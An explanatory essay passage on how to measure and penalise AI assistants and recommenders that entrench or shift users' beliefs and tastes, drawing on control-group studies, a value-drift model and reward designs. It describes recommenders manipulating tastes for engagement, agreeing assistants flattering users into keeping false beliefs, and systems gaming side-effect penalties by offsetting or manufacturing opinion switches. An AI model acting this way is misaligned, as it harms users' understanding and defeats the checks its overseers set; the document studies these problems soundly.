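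The running example is even more awkward for the movement test. These are the results for a large group of people who all followed each path:

| Situation | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot talks everyone up from 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.0225 | 0.1125 | Too little movement |
| No new evidence, credence stays at 0.80 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Agreeing assistant, twelve weeks | 0 | 0 | Pass |
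| Silent assistant, twelve weeks | 0.004 | −0.083 | Too much movement |

The silent assistant's users fail the test because they become less certain, going from 0.80 to 0.585. A rational group wouldn't all drift down like this, so the drift shows that 0.80 was too high to begin with. Like the static baseline, the test mistakenly counts their recovery from overconfidence as an error and passes the assistant that prevented that recovery.

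If the truth eventually becomes known, adding it as the final belief improves the test. Suppose people stay at 0.80 on a set of claims and only half prove true. The final jump to certainty then produces an average movement of 0.34, while uncertainty falls by only 0.16. The gap shows that people were overconfident, but not whether the assistant caused it. If 80 per cent of the claims prove true, both figures are 0.16 and the group passes, even if a narrow feed hid evidence that would have helped people distinguish the true claims from the false ones.

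To detect that loss, an evaluator could compare how far uncertainty fell among the feed's users and in a control group before the truth came out. If the control group moved to 0.95 or 0.20, as in the earlier example, its uncertainty would have fallen by 0.09, while the feed users' uncertainty would not have fallen. The movement test is still useful for checking that the control group became more certain because of evidence that sometimes went against them. But because the comparison needs a control group, the evaluator again needs the natural-change baseline.

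### Tastes

Neither test works well for tastes. A liking for jazz isn't true or false, so it can't be checked against evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann could measure whether AI advice improved people's accuracy only on tasks with a right answer. Batista and Griffiths note that matching what the user already has in mind is often right in creative work.

An evaluator could treat a rating as a forecast of enjoyment, but Augenblick and Rabin show that changes in such a forecast mean little unless the evaluator knows how uncertain the person was. Without that knowledge, the limits of the rating scale can help detect too much change but not too little. If someone expects to enjoy an album at 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and updates rationally, the expected total of their squared rating changes can't exceed $(10-7) \times (7-0) = 21$. A listener whose ratings never change has a total of zero, which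 is within that limit however narrow their feed is.

Some claims about taste are testable predictions. Suppose listeners say there is a 20 per cent chance that they would like an unfamiliar genre, and a music service plays it to a random group of them. If half like it, their predictions were too low, and a feed that never played the genre would have left the mistake uncorrected. But hearing the music may have changed their tastes, just as handling an onion changed the player's tastes in the cooking game. The trial can't show whether people discovered a taste or acquired it, so the evaluator still has to compare them with people who used a different feed or none.

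## When the comparison group has itself been shaped by AI

People who have never used AI would make the cleanest comparison group, but they are becoming hard to find. Someone who joins a control group may have already used a chatbot for two years, may discuss the news with friends who still use one, and may read AI-written articles. This exposure tends to make the control group resemble the group with the assistant, so a trial will usually understate the assistant's effect.

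### Control groups that have already met AI

People who avoid chatbots still read AI-generated or AI-edited text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that in August 2026 about 24 per cent of the web pages that automated crawlers can collect contained text a language model had written or edited, up from close to zero before 2022. The share in what people read is probably lower, because it was only 11.6 per cent on the most widely linked sites. On some pages, a model may only have tidied the grammar.

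Some people in control groups use AI when they aren't supposed to. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which about 13 per cent of the control group seem to have done so. The researchers found direct traces, such as chatbot-style formatting, for 6 per cent, and suspiciously sudden jumps in word count for another 7 per cent. AI use differed between the groups by about 70 percentage points instead of 100. If AI affects everyone equally, the measured effect in such a trial is only about 70 per cent of the true one.

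Researchers can prevent this with stricter rules. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) blocked the main AI sites for its control group and turned off Google's AI features, accepting that students don't normally search that way. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI safety tests, also suggests restricting which search engines and websites a control group can use. But stricter rules make the control group's experience less like what a person without the assistant would now have.

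A rule against using AI during a study can't remove the effects of earlier use. In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), a pilot study of undergraduates, writing confidence in the group without AI varied with how much its members usually relied on AI. The sample was too small to show how large this effect is.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A much larger experiment suggests that earlier use can determine a trial's result. In 2023, users of the social network X could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other for about seven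 weeks.

Of these people, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm on made their political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, on an index that covered policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The other 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed, and switching it off moved their attitudes by only 0.017 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.045 either way, so a reversal anywhere near 0.12 is very unlikely. Neither switch measurably affected party allegiance or hostility between the parties.

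The likely reason is that people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who were not switched. Gauthier and colleagues also found that the chronological feeds of people exposed to the algorithm would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who were not. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore gets a chronological feed that it has already influenced.

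If the researchers had recruited only people on the default algorithmic feed, they would have reported no effect on attitudes. Earlier exposure could explain the null result on Facebook in the same way, as Nyhan and colleagues suggested.

However, nobody in the X experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the two results come from different people. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older and more likely to have a degree. The contrast remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics. Personality or stronger political views could still influence both which feed people choose and how they respond to a new one, as an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge.

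The experiment is also mainly about changing people's minds. Entrenchment would come afterwards, if the newly followed accounts kept people from changing their minds back.

### An assistant with an outdated picture of its user

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) models a case where AI influence entrenches people's values from the start. In the model, people adjust their values as circumstances change, while a personal assistant keeps learning those values. Because the assistant learns from the past, its estimate is always slightly out of date, and its behaviour pulls the user back towards that estimate. Unlike reward lock-in, this doesn't require the assistant to gain anything from keeping the user the same.

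Let $V$ be the user's values, $M$ the assistant's picture of them, and $E$ the values that would best fit current circumstances. Two equations give the change in $V$ and $M$ at each step:

$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V)$$

$$\dot M = \lambda(V - M)$$

The learning weight $w$ sets how quickly people adapt to circumstances, $\lambda$ is the assistant's learning rate, and $\alpha$ is the strength of its pull. (The paper calls $\alpha$ "alignment strength".) Suppose circumstances drift steadily by $v$ per step. Eventually the user and the assistant both move at that speed too, each some distance behind. From the second equation, the assistant can move at speed $v$ only if it trails the user by $v/\lambda$. Putting this into the first equation gives the user's own lag:

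$$E - V = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\,v$$

The paper's default values are 0.05 for the learning weight, 0.1 for the assistant's learning rate and 0.002 for the drift. This table shows the results of using these values at three strengths of pull. A pull of zero means the assistant learns about the user but has no influence.

| Pull | User's lag behind circumstances | User's speed per step | Gap between user and assistant | Steps to make up 90% of a sudden change |
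|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 287 |

With a pull of 0.1, the user holds the values that suited circumstances 40 steps ago, instead of 20. But long-standing users change exactly as fast as people without an assistant, so a study that compares rates of change will find no difference. Comparing turnover won't reveal the delay either, because users change sides as often as everyone else, only later. A study has to compare positions at the same date, which requires either people without an assistant or some independent way to tell which values suit the circumstances.

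The assistant's accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. In this model, its error in predicting what users want is 0.02 whether it has no influence on them or a great deal, because the error depends on how fast the assistant learns and not on how strongly it influences users. A company could therefore mistake a small error for evidence that its assistant is following users faithfully. Users would have no reason to leave, since in the model their use of the assistant depends on the same error. With the default settings, the probability that they use it is 99.8 per cent in every row of the table.

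The lag grows if the assistant also filters what users learn about the world. Tomašev and colleagues model this by having people respond partly to their actual circumstances and partly to the assistant's picture of those circumstances. When the two parts are equal, the lag at a pull of 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18, while the gap between user and assistant stays at 0.02.

### Moments when the influence becomes visible

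Rates of change do differ for a while after someone starts or stops using the assistant. Suppose the assistant has been learning about a user without influencing them, and then begins to pull with a strength of 0.1. At first the pull exactly cancels the user's adaptation, so their values stop changing. As the lag grows, they slowly return to their old speed, and half the extra lag has built up after about 25 steps. If the assistant is then removed, the user's values at first change by 0.004 per step, twice the normal speed, and make up half the extra lag in 14 steps.

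In this model, stopping undoes the influence, but on X it seems not to have done so. The equations include nothing like a list of followed accounts that remains after the assistant is gone. A researcher who asks former users to wait a few weeks before joining a control group is assuming that their situation is more like the model than like X.

Sudden changes in circumstances also reveal the influence. Just after a shock, the assistant's picture of the user is still accurate, so it exerts no extra pull and users start adapting at the same speed as everyone else. The pull grows as they change. After 35 steps, people without an assistant have completed about 83 per cent of the change, compared with 60 per cent for those with a pull of 0.1. For a shock of 0.8, the size used in one of the paper's simulations, the difference is about 0.18, more than four times the difference under steady drift.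 An evaluator who already has a control group when a crisis or a new technology arrives could therefore learn more in a few months than in years of gradual change.

In the simulations, recovery took longest when the pull was above 0.25 and the learning rate below 0.1. One strongly influenced population, with a pull of 0.5, is better described as very slow to recover from an extreme shock than as "trapped", the word Tomašev and colleagues use. They prove that any such population eventually adapts if circumstances stop changing. The simulation ended 120 steps after the shock, when, according to the equations with default settings, users would still have more than a third of the distance to cover.

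All of these figures depend on the paper's assumptions. It treats values as points that move in proportion to the forces on them, gives every user the same settings, and supposes that everyone has an assistant. It doesn't estimate the pull from data on real people, so nobody knows whether 0.1 is realistic. It also assumes that adapting to circumstances is good. Tomašev and colleagues accept that this could be wrong. If society were drifting towards weaker protection of human rights, for example, an assistant that kept people's values from changing might protect those rights.

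### Influence that reaches people without an assistant

In the model, friends also pull each person towards the friends' average. With the default strength for this pull, 0.05, someone without an assistant whose friends all have one lags by 0.06 instead of 0.04. If researchers randomly gave assistants to half of a well-mixed population, people with one would lag by 0.07 and people without one by 0.05, because friends pull the two groups towards each other. The trial would find a difference of 0.02, which is half the difference between a population where everyone has an assistant and one where nobody does.

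Some people spread influence more than others. In the standard random network that Tomašev and colleagues simulated, giving 10 per cent of people an outdated assistant worsened the whole population's adaptation by about 10 per cent. The damage was much greater when those people were the best connected. If a trial leaves out journalists, teachers and popular commentators, most of the influence on its control group could therefore remain.

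Circumstances themselves may also slow down, because institutions respond partly to what people think. Tomašev and colleagues add a term that pulls $E$ towards the population's average values with strength $\kappa$. If technology and other outside forces push at speed $v_{\text{exo}}$, society as a whole settles at

$$v_{\text{ss}} = \frac{v_{\text{exo}}}{1 + \frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

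The paper calls this "double stagnation". If $\kappa$ is 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, and the outside push is 0.002, society moves at 0.001 per step without assistants and at about 0.00067 with them. After a thousand steps with assistants, it is roughly 0.33 behind where it would have been without them. Yet a few people without assistants or contacts who use them would be only about 0.013 ahead of everyone else, because they are adapting to the same slowed society. Even a perfectly run trial comparing these people with everyone else would therefore detect only the 0.013 difference between the groups and miss the 0.33 lag they share.

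### When everyone's chatbot learns from everyone

Each assistant in that model learns from one user. Developers also train new versions of a chatbot on data from many users at once, and *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu and colleagues, studies the resulting feedback loop. In its mathematical model, one AI and $N-1$ users try to estimate an unknown number. Users repeatedly take their own noisy measurements and combine them with the AI's estimate. They treat that estimate as independent evidence, but the AI built it from their earlier estimates, so they count their own opinions twice.

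Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI gives to each user's estimate and $\lambda_2$ the weight each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Each time opinions pass from the users to the AI and back, their weight is multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this product is above 1, the recycled opinions gain weight faster than new measurements can correct them, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. Otherwise, the group reaches the truth. With 100 users, the group goes wrong if both weights are above 0.1. Having millions of users doesn't guarantee this outcome, because people tend to give less weight to each opinion in a larger group.

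The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, which consulted an "authority" that had summarised their views. The group converged near one end of the scale on all four topics tested. This shows that language models can behave as the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence about people.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two random concepts tended to be. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics and religion. The trend in diversity turned abruptly downward on three dates when the site switched to a newer GPT version.

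Other results from the same data are less clear. Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Among the heaviest 1 per cent of users, diversity fell after new releases in all six versions of the analysis, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

A new version also has different abilities and a different style, which could change what people use it for without any feedback loop. Some users may have moved certain tasks from one model to another. Competitors' releases are an unlikely cause because they didn't coincide with the switches, but Qiu and colleagues accept that something else may have changed around the same time. The measure also tracks what people write about rather than what they believe.

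The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group that kept the old version. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run randomised trials, or that outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's replies. Either would show how the replies affect individual users. But withholding a chatbot from a few hundred people would leave the loop running for everyone else, so the trial couldn't measure the loop's effect on opinion in general.

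### Finding a better comparison group

Data from before AI came into wide use are certainly uncontaminated. Visokay and colleagues used web pages from before 2022, almost none of which could have been AI-written, to measure how often their detectors mistook human writing for AI writing. Using old data as the comparison is riskier for beliefs, because they naturally change faster in some periods than in others. In the DeepMind model, a person without an assistant would lag by 0.08 if circumstances drifted twice as fast as before, the same lag as a user with a pull of 0.1 at the old speed. Researchers who compared that person with old data would mistake the effect of faster drift for the effect of an assistant. Old surveys are better suited to showing which questions people used to change their minds about, and so which questions a trial should cover.

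A staggered roll-out gives a new feature to different groups on randomly assigned dates and compares them with those still waiting. Researchers can measure people as they start using the feature, when the influence is easiest to see, and separate the feature's effects from those of other events that month. If WildChat's users had received each new GPT version in random order, most of the doubts about dates would have disappeared. But the comparison ends when the last group gets the feature. In the DeepMind model, only half the eventual effect appears after 25 steps, and nine-tenths after about 100. A company that finishes its roll-out in six weeks will learn little about beliefs that take a year to change.

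Neither method stops people from influencing one another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends randomising units that match the way influence spreads, which may mean whole classes, workplaces or towns. In the DeepMind model, a trial that randomised towns with no contact between them would show the full difference of 0.04, while one that randomised individuals would show 0.02.

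Randomising towns requires a larger sample, because people in the same town tend to resemble one another. With 100 people per town and a correlation of just 0.02 between neighbours' answers, a trial needs about three times as many people to detect a given difference. Doubling the difference cuts the number needed to a quarter, so randomising towns would still be worthwhile. But if one in five of each person's contacts lived in a town from the other group, the difference would be only about 0.029, and randomising individuals would need fewer people. Even towns with no contact between them share national media and laws, so comparing them can't detect a slowdown in society as a whole.

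Late adopters are the easiest comparison group to find, but simply comparing them with users gives the results that are hardest to interpret. People who have avoided AI may be more cautious or more settled in their views, and either trait could affect how often they change their minds. Qiu and colleagues encountered a similar problem in WildChat, where diversity tended to fall with use among heavy users but rise among light ones, perhaps because people who found the chatbot unhelpful had stopped using it.

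It's better to recruit late adopters and randomly give half of them the assistant, much as Gauthier and colleagues did with people on X's chronological feed, so that both halves have the same reasons for having held out. The result may not apply to people who signed up on the first day, and some of the control group will probably start using AI before the trial ends. Researchers can record when they do, and ask everyone at the start how much they and their friends have used AI. An operator about to launch a product can do better by setting aside a random group, or some whole towns, before anyone has used it.

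## Turning the measurement into a penalty

A study detects suppressed change by finding that one group of people changed less than another. A penalty based on that difference trains the system as if all suppressed change were bad, but some people are better off staying as they were.

Three assistants could prevent the same amount of change, and so get the same natural-change score, when only one is a clear case of harm. The first works for Alice, a character in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any unhealthy food she asks for in future. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, and it refuses. The second belongs to a man who has started watching videos claiming that his local hospital invented an outbreak. Whenever he asks about the videos, the assistant gives him accurate figures, and he stays sceptical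 of the claim. The third, the clear case of harm, is the agreeing assistant from the running example, whose user would otherwise have partly given up a false belief.

### When suppressed change is a harm

An obvious way to tell these cases apart is to ask the people concerned. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed such a test for "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing options. As the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2023) explains in *Nudging for changing selves*, a nudge passes if the person would assent to it afterwards, if they had all the relevant evidence and made no errors in reasoning.

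The test depends on its idealised conditions. If an evaluator asked the agreeing assistant's user, the user would say the assistant had been right, because they still hold the belief. If the user had all the evidence, they would drop the belief and object to what the assistant had done. The test therefore gives the right answer for false beliefs, but only an evaluator who already knows what the evidence supports can apply it.

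Tastes and values are harder to handle than beliefs. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein pointed out that influence can change the values people use to judge it. In Pettigrew's example, a government nudges someone who prefers a child-free life into adopting, and the new parent is then glad of the nudge. Asking people whether they approve of the influence, both before and after it, would catch this case, since the person would have objected beforehand. It wouldn't catch entrenchment, because someone whose values never changed gives the same answer both times. Without the influence, their values would have changed, and they might then have objected to it.

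Pettigrew's own account includes that person. It treats someone's life as a series of selves and values each possible life by a weighted average of the values its selves assign to it. Suppose the person values the child-free life at 12 and a parent's life at 8, but would value a parent's life at 128 after adopting. If the present self has a weight of three-quarters and the future self a quarter, adopting is worth $0.75 \times 8 + 0.25 \times 128 = 38$, compared with 12 for staying child-free.

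Pettigrew uses these numbers to argue that the nudge could be legitimate after all. The same numbers apply to an app that kept this person from ever wanting a child. It would leave them with the life worth 12, even though they would never complain. With these figures, the future self needs only about 3 per cent of the weight for the app to count as harmful. If adopting would raise the value of a parent's life only to 16, the future self would need more than half the weight.

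Another of Pettigrew's examples shows that preventing a change can benefit someone. Before adopting, this person values a parent's life at 128 and a child-free life at 120. After adopting, they would value them at 12 and 8. They would prefer parenthood at both times, but the weighted value of adopting is 99, compared with 120 for not adopting.

These calculations need weights that nobody can observe. Pettigrew suggests inferring them from what the person and other people say and choose, but accepts that many people have never settled how much their future selves should count. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) concludes that people's own judgment may not give a single answer for life-changing decisions, since they might be happy either way. The same is probably true of many smaller changes in taste. A listener whose feed kept them on jazz may be as content as they would have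 been if it had led them to opera.

Alice's case is easier because she asked for help. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) distinguishes nudges that help people satisfy clear existing preferences or overcome a self-control problem from nudges that create the preferences people later use to judge them. Alice has a self-control problem. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) compares such cases to someone who wants five minutes on social media but knows they will want thirty once they log on. They can install an app beforehand that ends the session after five minutes. People tend to side with the earlier preference here because the later one is short-lived.

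That doesn't mean Alice's assistant may refuse forever. As Pettigrew notes, many philosophers think removing options reduces a person's autonomy, and a rule that people must always follow their earlier plans would give too much power to "the dead hand of the past". If Alice still wants the fast food a month later, after thinking it over, she has probably changed her mind. An assistant could allow for both possibilities by making her wait a few days before it cancels her original instruction.

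An evaluator can therefore check Alice's case against a record of what she asked for, and the other two cases against the facts about the outbreak and the false claim. The measured difference contains none of this information.

### Harming someone or failing to help them

The maker of the agreeing assistant might reply that the assistant left the user no worse off. On this view, it failed to improve the user's beliefs, which is less serious than damaging them.

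The reply works only if harm means being worse off than before. On another common account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Stealing a cheque from a neighbour's post would therefore harm the neighbour, even though it leaves them no poorer than yesterday. The agreeing assistant similarly stopped an improvement that was already on its way. The silent assistant is more like someone who never sent a cheque. Its user ends at 0.585, when a tutor could have got them to 0.10, but the assistant did nothing to hold them back.

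Krakovna and colleagues make the same distinction in their 2020 paper. They accept that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but don't count these as side effects because the agent didn't cause them.

The line is harder to draw for a feed. Suppose a woman would have given up a false belief after reading a certain article, but her feed never showed it. The feed took the article away from her if she would have read it in a newspaper that the feed replaced, but only failed to supply it if she would never have come across it otherwise. Comparing her feed with no feed counts only the first case as influence, while comparing it with an even-handed feed that includes the article counts both. An evaluator who chooses a baseline therefore settles much of the dispute about harm, perhaps without realising it.

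The right baseline may depend on what people can reasonably expect from the system. People don't expect a music app to correct their views on vaccines. But a medical assistant that says nothing about a patient's dangerous misunderstanding has failed at its job, so giving accurate information is a fairer baseline for it than staying silent.

### A recommender trained with a penalty

Carroll and colleagues added a penalty of this kind to training in their 2022 simulation. They represented each simulated user's tastes as an angle, and users were more likely to pick items whose angle was close to their own. Users also formed expectations about what the recommender would show them next, then shifted towards tastes that would be easier to satisfy, while still giving some weight to their existing tastes. For example, a user who was shown mostly cookery would gradually come to like it more.

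All the users began with tastes near 130 degrees. The researchers made users' choices more predictable when their tastes pointed in some directions than in others, and predictable users are easier to keep engaged. A recommender that planned ahead could therefore increase engagement by moving users' tastes towards the more predictable directions.

The penalised recommender was trained to maximise three terms with equal weight:

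$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(u_t) + \hat r_t(u_0) + \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\big]$$

Each term is the value of the item the user picked, judged by a different set of tastes. The user's current taste is $u_t$, so the first term is ordinary engagement. Their starting taste is $u_0$, and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ is the taste they would have developed with random recommendations, which serves as a proxy for natural change. Carroll and colleagues describe combining the terms as a way to hedge between several reasonable definitions of value.

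The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users. "Short-sighted" recommenders consider only the next step. The sums differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by starting tastes | Judged by natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
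| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users to new tastes. The items they ended up picking had negative value when judged by the tastes they started with or would naturally have developed. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum, the rise shows only that the training worked and doesn't show that the sum is a good measure of people's interests.

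A real operator wouldn't know how users' tastes change, so the researchers also trained a neural network to predict this from simulated users' past choices. A penalised recommender trained on these predictions still reached a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised one. The network ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than double the true figure, so an operator relying on it would have underestimated the problem.

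The simulation has two limits as evidence about entrenchment. One is that the second term still rewards loyalty to the person's starting tastes. Suppose someone's taste would naturally turn by 60 degrees, and the recommender can control both how far it turns and what the person picks. An item that matches a taste exactly is worth 1 to it, and an item 60 degrees away is worth 0.5. The three terms then give these totals:

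| What the recommender does | Current taste | Starting taste | Natural taste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the person still | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Lets them change fully | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Stops them halfway | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 2.73 |

This illustrative calculation is not from the paper. An objective with equal weights can score highest when half of a natural change is suppressed, and it gives the same score to suppressing all of the change as to suppressing none. Without the starting-taste term, letting the person change fully would score highest.

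The other limit is that the harmful recommender in the simulation pushed people towards new tastes. Carroll and colleagues say they chose the set-up so that the recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. They didn't include a recommender whose engagement depended on keeping people's tastes the same, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would detect one. Under the penalised long-horizon recommender, the items people picked suited their starting tastes better than either their current or their natural ones. That could mean the recommender was holding them back, but natural tastes were also more spread out, which may have made them harder to satisfy.

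### Whose ratings should count

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues considered the choice of objective more generally. They compared eight, which differ mainly in which version of the person judges the system's actions, and found a serious weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
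| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores objections that the system has talked them out of |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock people in |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have been | Can still reward unwanted influence |
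| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | May rule out nearly everything except inaction |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | May rule out everything except inaction |

Shortening the system's planning horizon can remove some incentives to influence people. For example, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist lowers reward at first and only raises it from the third step, so a system that plans one step ahead has no incentive to do it. But entrenchment doesn't require an early loss of reward. If a user enjoys being agreed with, agreeing earns reward immediately, so even a system with a short horizon can keep a belief in place one reply at a time.

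The *natural-shifts reward* deals with Bob's lock-in, because after the first step it uses the ratings of the Bob who would have recovered. But it fails for Derek, the would-be poet. Left alone, he would never become one or find out that he hates it, so the natural Derek would keep rating that life highly, and the system earns reward by pushing him into it.

It might not help much in the running example either. The person's natural credence falls towards 0.50 but never below it, so they would always lean at least slightly towards the false claim. If people like agreement whenever they lean that way, even the natural person's ratings would favour the agreeing assistant.

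The *constrained real-time reward* rules out influence directly. The system maximises people's ratings as they give them, but only under policies that satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

so that a person's states over time are distributed exactly as if the system had done nothing. This would forbid the agreeing assistant, but it would forbid the tutor too. Since a person's state includes their beliefs, an assistant that told someone when their train leaves would already break the rule. In most of the examples in the paper, the only policy that the constraint leaves is doing nothing.

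*Unambiguous desirability* allows influence, provided that every version of the person prefers the system's policy to inaction, or is at least indifferent. If $\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)$ is the total rating that version $\theta$ would give to policy $\pi$, the condition is

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \geq \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

If several policies qualify, the system picks one for which no other qualifying policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Like Pettigrew's account, this approach considers the person someone would have become, but it lets that person veto a policy instead of giving their preferences a weight. It would prevent a system from feeding Bob conspiracy theories, because the natural Bob objects. It would also prevent a system from talking him out of them if the influenced Bob objected,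 and it would stop Alice's assistant from refusing the fast food. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction qualifies, the designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

### Removing the incentive but not the effect

Farquhar and colleagues instead change what the system is rewarded for. Their *path-specific objective* calculates the reward for an action as if the delicate part of the world, such as a person's beliefs, had developed as it would under a default action. The system can still affect that part, but it gets no reward for doing so.

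In their first experiment, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path earns 10, but someone is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects the 10. An agent trained on the path-specific objective calculates its rewards as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. The objective therefore lets the agent respond to changes in the delicate state without giving it a reason to cause them.

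Suppose a mortgage broker's assistant earns a commission when the man who thinks renting is a waste of money buys a house. A path-specific objective would calculate the chance of that commission as if his belief had developed under the default policy, so the assistant would no longer have an incentive to keep him convinced. But if the assistant also earns a reward each time he likes a reply, and he likes being agreed with, it will keep agreeing with him, and his belief may not change.

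Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can leave such side effects. They say it is safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people are influenced in many directions. This argument is weaker for someone who takes most of their questions to one agreeable assistant. Experiments alone also can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

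The second experiment used a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on an article became more likely to return. Training with three versions of the path-specific objective reduced the drift in users' tastes compared with ordinary training, and click predictions were about as accurate.

The researchers measured drift as the distance from users' starting tastes, so a feed that froze everyone's tastes would have scored perfectly. That was reasonable in this simulation, because users' tastes changed only in response to what the site showed them. But since there was no natural change for a feed to suppress, the experiment couldn't have detected entrenchment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the broader problem that they don't really know what desirable behaviour towards users' preferences would be.

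### Offsetting, tutors and manufactured changes of mind

Even if designers have a good estimate of natural change and penalise any departure from it, the system may reduce the penalty in ways that make people worse off.

One of these is offsetting, which Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated in their vase-on-the-belt experiment. The agent earned a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt before it fell and broke. An agent with no penalty took the vase off and left it there, scoring 0.98 out of 1. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so under the inaction baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the 20-step episode. Under two of the penalties, agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back to break, scoring 0.

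A tutor trained with a natural-change penalty could do the same. Suppose it earns a one-off reward for a lesson that lowers the credence of the person in the running example from 0.80 to 0.10 in the first week. If the lesson's effect lasts, the weekly gaps between the person's credence and its natural course add up to 6.74 over twelve weeks. If the tutor talks the person back to their natural credence in the second week, the total is 0.67. The tutor keeps the reward either way, so with any positive penalty weight it scores higher by undoing the lesson.

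The stepwise baseline avoided offsetting in the vase experiment. But Krakovna and colleagues (2020) point out that offsetting is sometimes desirable, as when an agent opens a door and then closes it so that the wind doesn't break a vase. They suggest keeping the baseline that starts from the beginning and changing the task reward, so that the agent earns it in every state where the task is complete. A tutor would then earn its reward each week that the person could still check the evidence, and would lose it by talking them back into error. For this to work, the weekly reward would have to be larger than the weekly penalty.

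Even without offsetting, the penalty favours the wrong assistant. The tutoring assistant's natural-change score is 0.17 higher than the flattering one's, so with a penalty weight of $\beta$ it needs $0.17\beta$ more task reward to reach the same total reward. If the task reward comes from users' ratings, the flattering assistant may earn more of it, because people in the quarrel experiments rated endorsing replies higher.

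A penalty on turnover has its own loophole. Suppose 20 per cent of people in the evenly divided population would switch opinions in a year, but an assistant cuts this to 5 per cent. A penalty on the gap in turnover would apply to the missing 15 points. The assistant could then remove the penalty by persuading another 15 per cent of the population to switch, chosen at random from those who hadn't already.

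Turnover would be back at 20 per cent, but most of the people who switched would naturally have kept their opinion. Only a few of the random switches would happen to reach people whose change of mind had been suppressed. As a result, the share of the population holding a different opinion from the one they would naturally have had would rise from 15 per cent, before the assistant manufactured any switches, to about 25 per cent.

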